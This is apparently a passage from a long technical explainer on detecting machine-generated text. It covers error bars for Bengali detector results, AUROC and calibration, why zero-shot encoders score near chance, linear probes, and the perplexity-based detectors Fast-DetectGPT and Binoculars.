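The five zero-shot accuracies run from 49.02 to 50.34 percent. Whether such differences mean anything depends on the number of test texts. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger collection. If a model gets a share a of n independent questions right, the standard error of its accuracy is

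SE = √(a(1 − a) / n)

and a 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side. For an accuracy of 50 percent on 1,328 texts, the standard error is √(0.25 / 1,328), or 1.37 points, and the margin is 2.7 points. Anything between 47.3 and 52.7 percent is compatible with chance, and all five models are well inside this range. They also can't be ranked against one another, since the highest and lowest accuracy are only 1.3 points apart.

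Smaller tests have wider margins of error. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calculates a standard error of 4 percent for a model that gets half of 164 questions right. The margin is then nearly 8 points, so even 57 percent on such a test could be luck.

Two features of the Bengali data complicate the calculation. The first is the fixed balance. The formula treats the mix of human and machine texts as random, but Islam and colleagues set it at half and half, and a detector that flags everything gets exactly 50 percent on any balanced test. With the mix fixed and m texts in each class, the standard error is

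SE = ½ · √((TPR(1 − TPR) + FPR(1 − FPR)) / m)

This reduces the margin to 2.3 points for XLM-RoBERTa and to 0.4 for multilingual BERT. Each of the five accuracies still differs from 50 percent by no more than its own margin, so the conclusion holds.

The other complication is that the texts come in pairs, so a model's errors on a sentence and on its paraphrase may be related. Miller recommends clustered standard errors for such data, which account for correlation within each group. In two of Miller's examples, reading questions that share a passage and maths questions translated into several languages, the clustered errors were about 3 and 1.9 times as large as the simple ones. The effect here must be much smaller, because each group has only two members and, with a random split, only about a fifth of the test texts would have their partner in the test set. Even if a model always got both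 texts in a pair right or both wrong, the margin would grow only from 2.7 to about 2.9 points.

The fine-tuned results are far outside any such margin. XLM-RoBERTa, mDeBERTa and multilingual BERT can't be ranked against each other, because their scores are at most 0.7 points apart and each has a margin of about 1.5 points. BanglaBERT is probably a little worse and IndicBERT is clearly worse. These margins account only for the choice of test texts. Retraining with a different random seed could also change the results, and Islam and colleagues report only one figure per model.

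For close comparisons, Miller advises looking at the difference between two models on each question instead of comparing their averages. This cancels out some of the noise if the models tend to get the same questions wrong, but it requires their individual answers, not just a table of percentages.

### The weak signals that accuracy hides

AUROC does not depend on the classification threshold, so it can show whether a classifier scores machine texts higher than human ones even when it gives almost every text the same label.

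AUROC has a sampling error too. It is equal to the Mann–Whitney U statistic, a standard measure for comparing two groups by rank, divided by the number of pairs of one machine and one human text. If the scores carry no information, its variance is

Var(AUROC) = (n + 1) / (12 · n₀ · n₁)

where n₀ and n₁ are the sizes of the two groups and n is their sum, as *Stable Feature Selection with Applications to MALDI Imaging Mass Spectrometry Data* (2020) sets out. With 664 texts in each group, the standard error is 1.6 points and the 95 percent margin is 3.1 points. An uninformative model should land between 46.9 and 53.1.

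Only XLM-RoBERTa, with an AUC of 49.03, ranks the texts at about chance level. Multilingual BERT has an AUC of 58.06 and BanglaBERT 55.74, so their scores carry some information about who wrote the text. Multilingual BERT gave the machine text the higher score in about 58 of every 100 pairs of one human and one machine text. But it classified nearly all texts as machine-generated, so its accuracy of 50.26 percent does not reflect this ranking.

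The signal is still weak. If the scores of both groups followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 58 would correspond to an accuracy of about 56 percent at the best possible threshold. Moving the threshold would have improved multilingual BERT's result but left it much closer to 50 percent than to the 91 percent it reached after fine-tuning.

mDeBERTa and IndicBERT fall below the range, with 45.61 and 46.22. They tended to give the human sentences higher "machine" scores than the paraphrases. An AUROC below 50 often means that someone has read the scores in the wrong direction, according to He, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Four overlooked errors in ROC analysis*, a guide for doctors who evaluate diagnostic tests. Reversing the scores turns 45.61 into 54.39. In medicine there is often an independent reason to expect that a high or a low value indicates disease. Nothing comparable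 says that a paraphrase by GPT-3.5 should fit the label "human" better than the original does. A user would have to learn the direction from labelled texts, and the detector would no longer be zero-shot.

The two low values may also be partly due to chance. If all five models were uninformative, the chance of at least one falling outside a 95 percent margin would be over 20 percent. Adjusting for five comparisons widens the margin to about 4.1 points, so IndicBERT falls inside it and mDeBERTa remains just outside. The results for multilingual BERT and BanglaBERT are much harder to explain by chance.

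Islam and colleagues report zero-shot Brier scores from 0.253 for BanglaBERT to 0.378 for IndicBERT, and describe BanglaBERT as the best calibrated. Giving every text a probability of 0.5 would have scored 0.25, better than all five models. If a model's probabilities p are unrelated to the true labels, its expected Brier score on balanced data is 0.25 plus the average of (p − 0.5)². BanglaBERT's lower score therefore mainly reflects probabilities close to 0.5, typically within about 0.05, while IndicBERT's were typically about 0.36 away. Keeping such uninformative probabilities near 0.5 improves the Brier score without making the labels more accurate.

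Among the fine-tuned models, multilingual BERT has the best Brier score, 0.071, although XLM-RoBERTa has the highest accuracy and AUROC. Islam and colleagues find that XLM-RoBERTa's predicted probabilities deviate considerably from the actual shares of machine-generated texts. Its ranking of the texts is excellent, but a score of 0.7 should not be read as a 70 percent chance that a machine wrote the text.

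### Limits of the study

All the machine texts are paraphrases generated by GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, and the 91 percent applies only to that model and task. A paraphrase keeps the content of a human sentence, so a detector has to rely on wording and style rather than topic. Text that a model generates from scratch may be easier or harder to recognise, and text from newer models may differ in style from GPT-3.5's.

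The newer *A Benchmark Dataset for Human Vs. AI-Rewritten Bengali Text Detection* (2026) covers more generators. It contains 2,000 human texts from textbooks, literature and news articles published before 2020, each with a version rewritten by ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or DeepSeek. Researchers could use it to test whether a detector trained on one model's output recognises text from the others, though it too is limited to rewriting.

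The zero-shot results also depend on how the labels are worded. Wording made a large difference when Yin and colleagues sorted questions by topic, but Islam and colleagues report one result per encoder and don't compare wordings. They also used only one procedure per encoder, so their results don't show whether multilingual BERT would have done better or worse than XLM-RoBERTa if both had used label similarity. The zero-shot versions of XLM-RoBERTa and mDeBERTa had been trained on NLI, while the fine-tuned versions seem to have started from the plain encoders, so for these two the comparison isn't strictly between the same model before and after fine-tuning.

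The split between training and test data matters only for the fine-tuned results. Islam and colleagues say that they balanced the classes, but they don't mention keeping each sentence together with its paraphrase. If they assigned the texts individually, about 60 percent of the test texts, or some 800, had their counterpart in the training set. This overlap could lower the accuracy if a model memorized a human sentence in training and then labeled its close paraphrase "human" too. It could also raise the accuracy if the model learned that a near-copy of a training text usually has the opposite label, but that pattern would be useless on new material.

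*The Erosion of LLM Signatures* (2025), which tests whether detectors can recognise machine-generated research ideas after repeated paraphrasing, avoids the problem. It assigns each research problem, with the original idea and all its paraphrases, to either the training or the test set, and averages the results over three random splits. The Bengali data could be split in a similar way, with each sentence and its paraphrase kept in the same set. If XLM-RoBERTa still got about 91 percent right, the overlap between pairs would not explain its accuracy.

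## Why the untrained encoder lands near chance, and how to find the cause

An untrained encoder may get only half the texts right because it produces nearly the same vectors for human and machine texts. Or the vectors may differ, but the procedure that turns them into labels may fail to detect the difference. Most of the evidence suggests that the procedure is at fault, and different labeling procedures fail in different ways.

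### Labels that name an origin

NLI training teaches a model to judge whether a statement follows from what a sentence describes. For example, "A man is tuning his guitar" entails "A man has an instrument". Similarly, a review that calls a film dull supports "This review is negative", so zero-shot classification works for sentiment and, less well, for topics.

The sentence "The museum reopened in May after two years of repairs" does not state or imply who wrote it, and a person or a language model could produce it word for word. The correct NLI label for the hypothesis "This text was written by a machine" is therefore "neutral", as it is for almost any other text, whoever wrote it. The exceptions are texts that mention their own origin, such as a chatbot's reply that begins "As an AI language model". Even a perfect NLI model would be useless as a detector, because it would give human and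 machine texts the same scores.

Real NLI models give slightly different scores to different texts, and the software picks a label however small the difference. An article about robots might get a higher entailment score for "a machine" because the topics are related. A model can also associate the wrong features with AI. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked six open text-writing models whether German texts came from a person or an AI. On short chat messages, most of the versions trained as assistants treated long words, nouns and adjectives as signs of AI, although the AI messages in that collection used more verbs and a more varied vocabulary than the human ones. Laubrock did not test encoders, but nothing in an encoder's pretraining or NLI training would prevent the same mistake.

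Label similarity has a related problem. The vector for "a text written by a machine" reflects the phrase's topic, which is texts and machines. The cosine therefore measures how close the museum sentence is to that topic, not whether the sentence resembles a language model's output.

### Biased label words

A classifier can also have a bias toward one label that is independent of the text. In Laubrock's test, the base version of OLMo 2 favoured "AI" for 89 percent of the chat messages when the question listed the two options in one order, and for none when the order was reversed.

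Liusie, Manakul and Gales (2023), in *Mitigating Word Bias in Zero-shot Prompt-based Classifiers*, proposed a correction that needs no labelled examples. It applies to classifiers that compare the probabilities of label words, as the fill-in-the-blank method does. Each class gets a weight, and the user adjusts the weights until the average probability of each class matches its expected share of the texts. With two classes, the weight for "human" can stay at 1, which leaves one number α to find. If p is the original probability of "machine", the corrected one is

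p′ = αp / (αp + 1 − p)

Suppose a classifier gives three texts probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 for "machine". The average is 0.2, and the classifier labels all three "human". If the user expects half of texts to be machine-generated, α has to rise to about 4.4. The probabilities then become 0.33, 0.52 and 0.65, which average one half, and the classifier labels the second and third texts "machine".

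Another version works without a collection of texts. The user runs the prompt with an empty text and divides each label word's original probability by its probability in the empty prompt. In the earlier fill-in-the-blank example, the museum sentence gave "machine" a probability of 0.002 and "human" 0.006. If the empty prompt gives 0.001 and 0.004, the ratios are 2 and 1.5. The corrected probability of "machine" is then 2/3.5, or 0.57, and the predicted label changes from "human" to "machine".

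Liusie and colleagues tested both versions on FlanT5, a text-writing model trained to follow instructions. For each task, they combined six prompts with 25 or more sets of label words. The table gives the average accuracy in percent. The last column shows the accuracy with the best possible weights, found using labelled data.

| Task | No correction | Empty text | Equal averages | Best weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
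| Sentiment, IMDB | 85.4 | 92.1 | 93.1 | 93.5 |
| Sentiment, Rotten Tomatoes | 78.8 | 89.1 | 90.9 | 91.2 |
| Sentiment, Amazon | 86.0 | 95.0 | 96.0 | 96.1 |
| Inference, SNLI | 45.2 | 75.2 | 78.5 | 79.4 |
| Inference, MNLI | 43.5 | 66.1 | 69.8 | 70.8 |
| Paraphrase, QQP | 65.4 | 77.4 | 79.1 | 82.3 |

Equalising the averages comes within about one point of the best weights on every task except paraphrase detection. It also makes the choice of prompts and label words matter less. On IMDB, the standard deviation across these choices falls from 12.7 to 3.3 points.

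These gains don't mean that the correction would rescue a detector of machine-generated text, which Liusie and colleagues did not test. In terms of log-odds, the formula becomes

ln(p′ / (1 − p′)) = ln(p / (1 − p)) + ln α

The correction shifts every text's score by the same amount, ln α, which is equivalent to moving the threshold, so the order of the texts and the AUROC don't change. It helped with sentiment because FlanT5 already ranked positive reviews above negative ones. If a detector's AUROC is 0.5, the correction turns a constant predictor into one that flags about half the texts, and accuracy on a balanced test stays near 50 percent.

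The correction also requires the user to guess the share of texts in each class. If the user assumes equal shares and adjusts the detector to flag 50 of 100 texts, but only 10 are machine-generated, at least 40 of the flags are false.

### A large shared part in the vectors

Label similarity can give every text the same label for a geometric reason. Let m be the average of all the text vectors. The vector of text i is then

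vᵢ = m + dᵢ

where dᵢ is that text's deviation from the average. Let a and b be the vectors of the labels "machine" and "person", scaled to length 1. The predicted label depends on the difference between the text's two cosines:

cos(vᵢ, a) − cos(vᵢ, b) = (m · (a − b) + dᵢ · (a − b)) / |vᵢ|

The denominator is always positive, so only the numerator decides the label. Its first term, m · (a − b), is the same for every text. Only the second depends on the text, and it can be at most |dᵢ| · |a − b|. All texts therefore get the same label if, for each of them,

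|dᵢ| / |m| < |cos(m, a − b)|

For instance, if no deviation is longer than a tenth of the average vector, an angle of 80 degrees between m and a − b (cosine 0.17) is enough.

A two-dimensional example shows how much information this can hide. Suppose every machine text is at (10, 3) and every human text is at (10, 1), with an average of (10, 2). A horizontal line separates the two groups perfectly. Suppose also that the label vectors are (0.8, 0.6) for "machine" and (0.6, 0.8) for "person".

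| Text | Cosine with "machine" | Cosine with "person" | Difference | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine, (10, 3) | 0.939 | 0.805 | 0.134 | Machine |
| Human, (10, 1) | 0.856 | 0.677 | 0.179 | Machine |

The detector labels everything "machine" and gets 50 percent on a balanced test. Its AUROC is 0 because the human texts have the larger difference. Subtracting the average from every text vector would not help. It would leave (0, 1) and (0, −1), so both kinds of text would get the wrong label and accuracy would fall to zero. The labels would then depend only on how each text deviates from the average, but the direction between the two label descriptions would still not match the direction that separates human from machine texts.

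Real encoders do have large shared parts. *Robust AI-Generated Text Detection by Restricted Embeddings* (Kuznetsov, Tulchinskii and colleagues, 2024) cites several studies that found "outlier dimensions", single entries with an unusually high mean or variance, in BERT and RoBERTa. An entry with a high mean adds nearly the same large number to every text's vector. This would explain why two of the Bengali encoders labelled over 99 percent of the texts "machine" while their AUROC was above 0.5, but nobody has published the vectors to confirm it.

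### Random heads average exactly 50 percent

For an untrained classification head, no evidence about the texts is needed to predict the average result. A head with two classes picks "machine" if

(w₁ − w₀) · C > 0

where C is the encoder's vector for the text and w₁ and w₀ are the head's weights for "machine" and "human". The software normally draws the weights from a distribution that is symmetric around zero and adds no constant. Reversing the sign of every weight reverses the inequality, and with it the label of every text. All correct labels become wrong and all wrong ones correct, so an accuracy of a becomes 1 − a. Because the original and the reversed head are equally likely, the average over all random heads is

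(a + (1 − a)) / 2 = 1/2

Some encoders have a head with more than one layer, but reversing the last layer has the same effect. The result holds for any encoder, language or quality of vectors, and also when the test is unbalanced. If 90 percent of the texts are human-written, random heads still average 50 percent accuracy. Their average AUROC is 0.5 by the same argument.

A single random head can score anything from 0 to 100 percent, but a large shared part in the vectors makes 50 percent by far the most likely score on a balanced test. In the two-entry example, the vectors for the machine and human texts are only 11 degrees apart. A random head separates them only if its boundary falls between them, which happens about 6 percent of the time (11 degrees out of 180). It then gets either everything right or everything wrong. The other 94 percent of heads give both kinds of text the same label,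 so they score 50 percent.

### Can the texts be told apart at all?

The rival explanation is that human and machine texts are too similar for any detector. The total variation distance (TV) between the two kinds of writing offers a way to check this. A detector's true-positive rate can exceed its false-positive rate by at most TV, so the ROC curve never rises above FPR + TV, and it can't rise above 1 either. The area under this ceiling is the bound that Ghosal and colleagues give:

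AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

The right-hand side equals 1 − (1 − TV)²/2, so the inequality can be turned round to infer TV from a detector's performance:

TV ≥ 1 − √(2(1 − AUROC))

After fine-tuning, XLM-RoBERTa reached an AUROC of 0.969 on the Bengali texts. The formula gives a minimum TV of 1 − √0.062, or about 0.75, apart from sampling error. The model's error rates gave a higher minimum of about 0.83, but the formula also works for studies that report only the AUROC. Either minimum is too high for the similarity of the texts to explain the scores near 50 percent.

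This inference works in only one direction. An AUROC of 0.5 gives TV ≥ 0, which is always true, so we can't tell from one detector's failure whether another could succeed. A high TV also doesn't show that the texts differ in a way typical of machine writing, because differences in length, formatting or choice of sources also count.

The bound also concerns the texts, not the encoder's original vectors. Fine-tuning changes the encoder's weights, so it could create a separation that those vectors lacked. Researchers use a linear probe to find out what the original vectors contain.

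### The signal in fixed vectors

Quaremba, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text*, ran the most extensive test of this kind, using Llama-3-8B, a text-writing model with 8 billion parameters. Their main method has four steps:

1. The unchanged model reads a text, and the software records the vector at the last token in each layer.
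2. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the vectors vary most, reduces each vector from 4,096 numbers to 100.
3. A logistic regression for each layer learns from labelled texts which direction separates machine from human vectors.
4. The score of a new text is its position along this direction, averaged over all layers.

The researchers took four subsets from each of four benchmarks, for 16 settings in total. In each setting they drew 1,500 texts for training and 500 for testing, half of them machine-generated. They compared the probes with 16 other detectors, eight they classed as zero-shot and eight as supervised. One of the supervised detectors was a fully fine-tuned encoder, XLM-RoBERTa-base for the multilingual benchmark and RoBERTa-base for the others.

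The table gives the AUROC of the layer-averaged probe and the fine-tuned encoder, averaged over the four subsets of each benchmark. "Same" means the training and test texts came from the same subset, and "Other" means they came from two different subsets.

| Benchmark | Subsets | Probe, same | Encoder, same | Probe, other | Encoder, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DetectRL | Four domains, such as news and reviews | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.974 | 0.853 |
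| MultiSocial | English, German, Russian, Chinese | 0.939 | 0.860 | 0.895 | 0.764 |
| RAID | Four generators | 0.988 | 0.966 | 0.970 | 0.947 |
| TSM-Bench | Four Wikipedia editing tasks | 0.947 | 0.854 | 0.892 | 0.788 |

On texts from the same subset, the probe matched or beat all 16 detectors in every setting. Its largest lead was on Wikipedia paragraphs that a language model had extended, where its AUROC was 0.942, compared with 0.754 for the best competitor, the fine-tuned encoder. That encoder trained for only two passes over only 1,500 texts, so more data might narrow the gap.

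The probes also needed few labels. When Quaremba and colleagues varied the number of training texts for one subset of each benchmark, the probes came close to their best AUROC with 10 to 100 labelled texts, and their results depended less on the choice of texts than the fine-tuned encoder's did. The main version of this experiment used all 1,500 training texts, without their labels, for the principal component analysis, but repeating it without that step gave the same pattern. A linear classifier could hardly learn to recognise machine writing from so few examples unless the vectors already separated the two kinds of text.

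Other experiments support this reading. Nonlinear classifiers did worse than linear ones on the same vectors. In plots of Wikipedia texts, human and machine vectors overlapped in the first layer but were separate by the sixth. The machine vectors also varied less, with more of their variation along a single direction. The method works less well on very short texts. On scientific abstracts from arXiv, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.85 with 25 characters per text to 0.97 with 125 and almost 1 with 400.

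The study's main limitation for this question is that it used Llama-3-8B, which is about 15 times as large as the larger XLM-RoBERTa and processes text from left to right, so its last vector can draw on the whole text. Size seems to matter little. When Quaremba and colleagues replaced Llama with Qwen-0.6B, which is about as large as XLM-RoBERTa, the AUROC on the Wikipedia tasks fell by at most 0.04. The choice of vector matters more, since averaging over all tokens, as label similarity usually does, lowered the AUROC by up to 0.16. The study did not test a probe on the full vectors of an encoder.

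The researchers also say that their results don't establish a universal direction for machine writing. The directions they found were very similar within each benchmark but only moderately similar across benchmarks. Laubrock found that a probe trained on German newspaper articles ranked short chat messages the wrong way round, with a typical AUROC of about 0.37 in two versions of the Gemma 3 model. Features that mark machine text in one genre can mark human text in another, so a direction learned from one kind of text may not work on a very different kind.

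Laubrock's study is also the clearest evidence that a model can fail to use information it has, because it compares probes and direct answers in the same models. The probes had a median AUROC of about 0.83 on chat messages of 25 words, 0.97 on newspaper articles and above 0.99 on textbook summaries. The models' direct answers were often close to chance or worse. In one of the worst cases, an assistant version of Qwen3 had an AUROC of about 0.18 on the newspaper articles, so it usually rated the human texts as more likely to be AI-generated. Much of the signal was simple, since classifiers that only counted words and word pairs did at least as well as the probes.

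### The same test on encoders

English encoders give similar results. Kuznetsov and colleagues trained logistic regressions on the averaged token vectors of an unchanged RoBERTa, using balanced sets of texts from five domains and five generators. Accuracy was almost perfect when training and test texts came from the same domain, so averaging does not destroy the signal. Label similarity compares the same kind of averaged vector with label descriptions. However, the classifiers also learned a great deal about the domain, and their accuracy fell to 73.0 percent on average in other domains. It was 54 percent when they were trained on arXiv abstracts and tested on WikiHow guides. Part of the loss came from irrelevant information in the vectors. On another dataset, removing selected entries from BERT's vectors raised accuracy in new domains from 82.4 to 92.1 percent.

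*Detecting the Machine* (2026) used MiniLM, a small encoder for comparing sentences, whose vectors have only 384 entries. In the reported tests, simple classifiers trained on these vectors had an AUROC of 0.976 to 1.000 on text from the same generator and 0.755 to 0.941 on text from a different one.

There is much less evidence for multilingual encoders. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Robust Detection of AI-Generated Texts* (2023) used an unchanged XLM-RoBERTa-base but reduced each text's token vectors to one number, an estimate of how many dimensions they fill. In the comparison by Quaremba and colleagues, a classifier that used this number had an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.77. This result is only weak evidence about the full vectors, because a single number can discard most of what they contain.

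Kim, Zhang and Jurgens (2025) ran the closest test in *Leveraging Multilingual Training for Authorship Representation*. They trained XLM-RoBERTa-large on texts by over 4.5 million authors in 36 languages to give texts by the same author similar vectors. They then froze the encoder and trained a logistic regression on its vectors to detect machine-generated text in 11 languages. Accuracy ranged from 87.0 percent in Arabic to 93.3 percent in English.

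These high accuracies may mean little in some languages. The texts come from *MULTITuDE* (2023), a benchmark with eight generators. If each human text comes with one text from each generator, a classifier that always answers "machine" is right 8/9 of the time, or 88.9 percent. The accuracies for Catalan, Chinese, Dutch and Ukrainian are all within 0.2 points of that. Kim and colleagues report neither AUROC nor the accuracy of a constant predictor for this test. The results for English, German, Spanish and Russian, all above 91 percent, are better evidence of a signal, but the encoder had already been trained extensively on writing style.

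A probe on an unchanged multilingual BERT or XLM-RoBERTa would close this gap. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026), which examines an unchanged English BERT, names these two encoders as a natural next step. Running the probe on the Bengali texts would take minutes on an ordinary computer. The results for English encoders suggest it would score well above chance, but multilingual vectors may be less informative in languages with little pretraining data.

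### Finding the cause in six steps

A user whose classifier scores near 50 percent can narrow down the cause with a modest number of labelled texts. The figures below assume a test set of 100 human and 100 machine texts, plus 50 others for the probe. At this test set size, the AUROC of an uninformative detector should fall between 0.42 and 0.58 in 95 percent of cases.

1. Count the predicted labels. If over 95 percent are the same, the detector is close to a constant predictor, and its accuracy says almost nothing about the scores underneath. The user should then load the model again with a different random seed. If the predictions change, the classification head is random and the test has to start over with another procedure. If both labels are common, a misplaced threshold is a less likely explanation, and the scores themselves are probably uninformative.

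2. Compute the AUROC from the scores, not from the labels. A value above 0.58 means that the detector ranks the texts better than chance and that the threshold is hiding at least some of this. A value between 0.42 and 0.58 means that any signal is too weak to show up in 200 texts. The software should compute the AUROC from unrounded scores, because rounding can create ties between texts that differ only slightly.

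3. Check for reversal if the AUROC is below 0.42. The most common cause is a mix-up in the code, where the score for class 0 is taken as the score for "machine". If the code is correct, the model really does associate machine texts with the label "human", as several of Laubrock's models did. The user can then reverse the scores, but should confirm the result on new labelled texts from every genre in which the detector will run.

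4. Equalise the class shares. On a balanced test, the user can set the threshold at the median score, so that the detector flags half the texts, or apply the correction by Liusie and colleagues. If accuracy rises clearly, label bias or a shared part in the vectors had pushed the texts to one side of the threshold. The AUROC indicates how much to expect. With bell-shaped scores of equal spread, an AUROC of 0.6 allows an accuracy of about 57 percent, 0.7 about 64 percent and 0.9 about 82 percent. If accuracy stays near 50 percent, the threshold was not the main problem.

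5. Reword the labels and compute the AUROC again. Descriptions of style, such as "a formal text without personal details", give the model something that it can find in the text. A large improvement means that the wording was an obstacle. But trying many wordings also produces lucky results. If 20 uninformative wordings gave independent results, the chance that at least one would fall outside the range from 0.42 to 0.58 would be 64 percent. The user should therefore choose the wording on one half of the labelled texts and measure the AUROC on the other half. If no wording helps, the label descriptions probably don't match the difference between the texts.

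6. Fit a linear probe on the encoder's vectors for the 50 extra texts, 25 of each kind, and test it on the other 200. Its accuracy on the 50 training texts is meaningless, because a linear classifier with 768 or more inputs can usually fit any labels for so few texts. A human text and its machine paraphrase must stay on the same side of the split. As a control, the user can shuffle the training labels and fit the probe many times, which should bring the average AUROC down to about 0.5.

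A probe with an AUROC of 0.8 or more shows that the encoder's vectors separate the two kinds of text and that the zero-shot procedure failed to use this separation. The probe can also serve as a simple detector for texts like those in the sample, and fine-tuning is likely to improve on it. If the labels in step 5 worked nearly as well as the probe, the zero-shot procedure may be good enough with those labels.

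A probe score near 0.5 is harder to interpret, because fifty texts may be too few, the signal may be in another layer, or it may not be linear. The user can try a few hundred texts, vectors from the middle layers, and a classifier based on word counts, which doesn't use the encoder. If word counts work and the probe doesn't, the problem is in the vectors, and fine-tuning may solve it. If everything fails, including fine-tuning on a large training set, the human and machine texts may be too similar or too short. Combining several texts from the same source can then help. According to the theory that Ghosal and colleagues summarise, the number of independent texts needed is at least proportional to 1/TV², where TV is the total variation distance between human and machine writing, so halving that distance quadruples the minimum number of texts.

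## Zero-shot detectors that use a language model's probabilities or answers

Statistical zero-shot detectors assume that machine-generated text is more predictable to a language model than human text. This assumption determines which scores indicate machine text, so the detectors can beat chance without labelled examples. Chat models asked to classify a text start from a less definite assumption, and their results depend heavily on the prompt.

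### Predictability as a signal

A text-writing model picks mostly tokens to which it gives a high probability. People choose words to express something, and often arrive at one that a model rates as unlikely. The simplest detector averages the log-probabilities that a scoring model p gives to the L tokens of a text x:

ℓ(x) = (1/L) · Σ log p(xⱼ | x₁ … xⱼ₋₁)

This average log-likelihood, ℓ, is never above zero, and it is closer to zero for more predictable texts. Perplexity, e^(−ℓ), ranks texts in the reverse order, so more predictable texts have lower perplexity.

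*Detecting the Machine*, published in March 2026, measured perplexity on two English collections of answers to questions. The machine answers come from ChatGPT in HC3 and from the open model Mistral-7B in ELI5. The researchers matched human and machine answers to within 20 percent in length. With GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model of 117 million parameters, as the scoring model, the median perplexity on HC3 was 44.3 for human answers and 11.4 for ChatGPT's. On ELI5 it was 40.4 for human answers and 18.0 for Mistral's. Across five scoring models, perplexity alone gave an AUROC between 0.89 and 0.93. Larger scoring models had no consistent advantage. GPT-2 XL, about 13 times the size of GPT-2 Small, did slightly worse on HC3 and slightly better on ELI5.

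The signal also depends on the generator's temperature, a setting that controls how it picks tokens. Lower temperatures make it choose the most likely tokens more often. The main test in *Fast-DetectGPT* covers five open models and three kinds of text, and average log-likelihood had an AUROC of 0.868 on it. The AUROC rose to 0.978 when the same models generated text at a temperature of 0.8, and to 0.997 at 0.6.

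### Allowing for the context

A machine-written text can have a low average log-likelihood simply because its subject is unusual. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, call this the capybara problem. They asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The answer is predictable given the prompt, but a detector scores it without the prompt, and few texts mention both capybaras and astrophysics. The text's log-perplexity (−ℓ) was 2.20, well above the average for both human and machine texts, so a simple threshold would have classified it as human.

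Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars therefore compare each token with what a language model would have been likely to write at that point. They use a second model q, which reads the same text and must share the scoring model's vocabulary. If q had picked the token at position j, the average log-probability under the scoring model would have been

μⱼ = Σ q(w) · log p(w)

where the sum runs over all tokens w in the vocabulary, and both probabilities take the preceding text into account. The variance of the log-probability is

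σⱼ² = Σ q(w) · (log p(w))² − μⱼ²

Fast-DetectGPT's score, the conditional probability curvature, is the difference between the actual and the expected log-probability, in units of the standard deviation:

d(x) = (Σ log p(xⱼ) − Σ μⱼ) / √(Σ σⱼ²)

Binoculars divides the same two quantities:

B(x) = Σ log p(xⱼ) / Σ μⱼ

A high d or a low B suggests that a machine wrote the text. In the standard version of Binoculars, p is Falcon-7B-Instruct and q is Falcon-7B, the same model before it was trained as an assistant. Hans and colleagues' general formula takes the numerator from the other model, but their experiments and the implementation in *CrisisFake* (2026), a benchmark of disaster-related posts, use the arrangement given here.

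This example uses the phrase "The museum reopened in May" and counts each word as one token. It assumes only two kinds of context. In a narrow context the models assign probabilities to four words, and in an open one to five. Logarithms are to base 2, so a probability of 1/4 becomes −2. Changing the base would not change d or B.

| Context | Probabilities under p | Probabilities under q | μ | σ² |
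|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/8 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | −1.6 | 0.64 |
| Open | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/8, 1/8 | 0.2 for each word | −2.4 | 0.24 |

For the narrow context, μ is 0.6 · (−1) + 0.2 · (−2) + 0.1 · (−3) + 0.1 · (−3) = −1.6. Suppose further that every word in the phrase is one of the scoring model's top choices:

| Token | Context | log₂ p | μ | σ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | Narrow | −1 | −1.6 | 0.64 |
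| museum | Open | −2 | −2.4 | 0.24 |
| reopened | Open | −2 | −2.4 | 0.24 |
| in | Narrow | −1 | −1.6 | 0.64 |
| May | Open | −2 | −2.4 | 0.24 |
| Sum | | −8 | −10.4 | 2.00 |

The three scores are

ℓ = −8/5 = −1.6

d = (−8 + 10.4) / √2.00 ≈ 1.70

B = −8 / −10.4 ≈ 0.77

Suppose another phrase has five tokens, all in narrow contexts, with log-probabilities of −1, −1, −2, −2 and −2. They also add up to −8, so the average log-likelihood is again −1.6. But the expected sum is now 5 · (−1.6) = −8, which makes d zero and B 1. This writer made less likely choices in easier contexts. Binoculars labels a text "machine" if B is below 0.901, so it would flag the museum phrase and pass this one. It correctly flags the capybara text, which has a B of 0.73.

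If the generator picked its tokens exactly according to q's probabilities, the expected value of d would be zero, because μⱼ is by definition the average under q. Machine texts score higher only if their generator favours likely tokens more strongly than q does, as most generators do in practice. *Fast-DetectGPT* reports a d of around 3 for machine texts and close to 0 for human ones. The method works better on ChatGPT's text (AUROC 0.96) than on text from the older GPT-3 (0.87), and the paper suggests that training a model as an assistant may push it toward high-probability tokens.

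DetectGPT, the 2023 predecessor of Fast-DetectGPT, looked for a similar difference. A separate model rewrote the text about a hundred times, changing around 15 percent of the tokens each time, and the scoring model computed the probability of each version. If the original was clearly more probable than its rewrites, DetectGPT classified it as machine-generated. On one set of news texts, this took about 22 hours, compared with four minutes for Fast-DetectGPT. Fast-DetectGPT is also more accurate, so DetectGPT now serves mainly as a baseline.

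Current work uses the same formulas with different models. *SPADE* (2026) runs Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT with pairs of models from the Falcon, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 families. It also includes NTS, a newer detector that needs only one model. NTS scores the text at a high and a low temperature and uses the difference between the two scores.

### Unfamiliar generators and edited text

These methods can be very accurate on ordinary English text from well-known models. Hans and colleagues report that Binoculars detected over 90 percent of ChatGPT's news articles, stories and student essays while flagging 0.01 percent of human texts. It also detected 92 percent of GPT-3's answers and 90 percent of GPT-4's in a multi-task collection. Asking a Llama 2 model to write like a pirate lowered the detection rate by only one percentage point.

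The next table gives average AUROCs from *Fast-DetectGPT* on news, stories and medical answers. The scoring model is GPT-Neo, with 2.7 billion parameters. RoBERTa-large in the table is OpenAI's 2019 detector for GPT-2 text.

| Detector | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | ChatGPT, paraphrased | ChatGPT, words swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Average log-likelihood | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
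| DetectGPT | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
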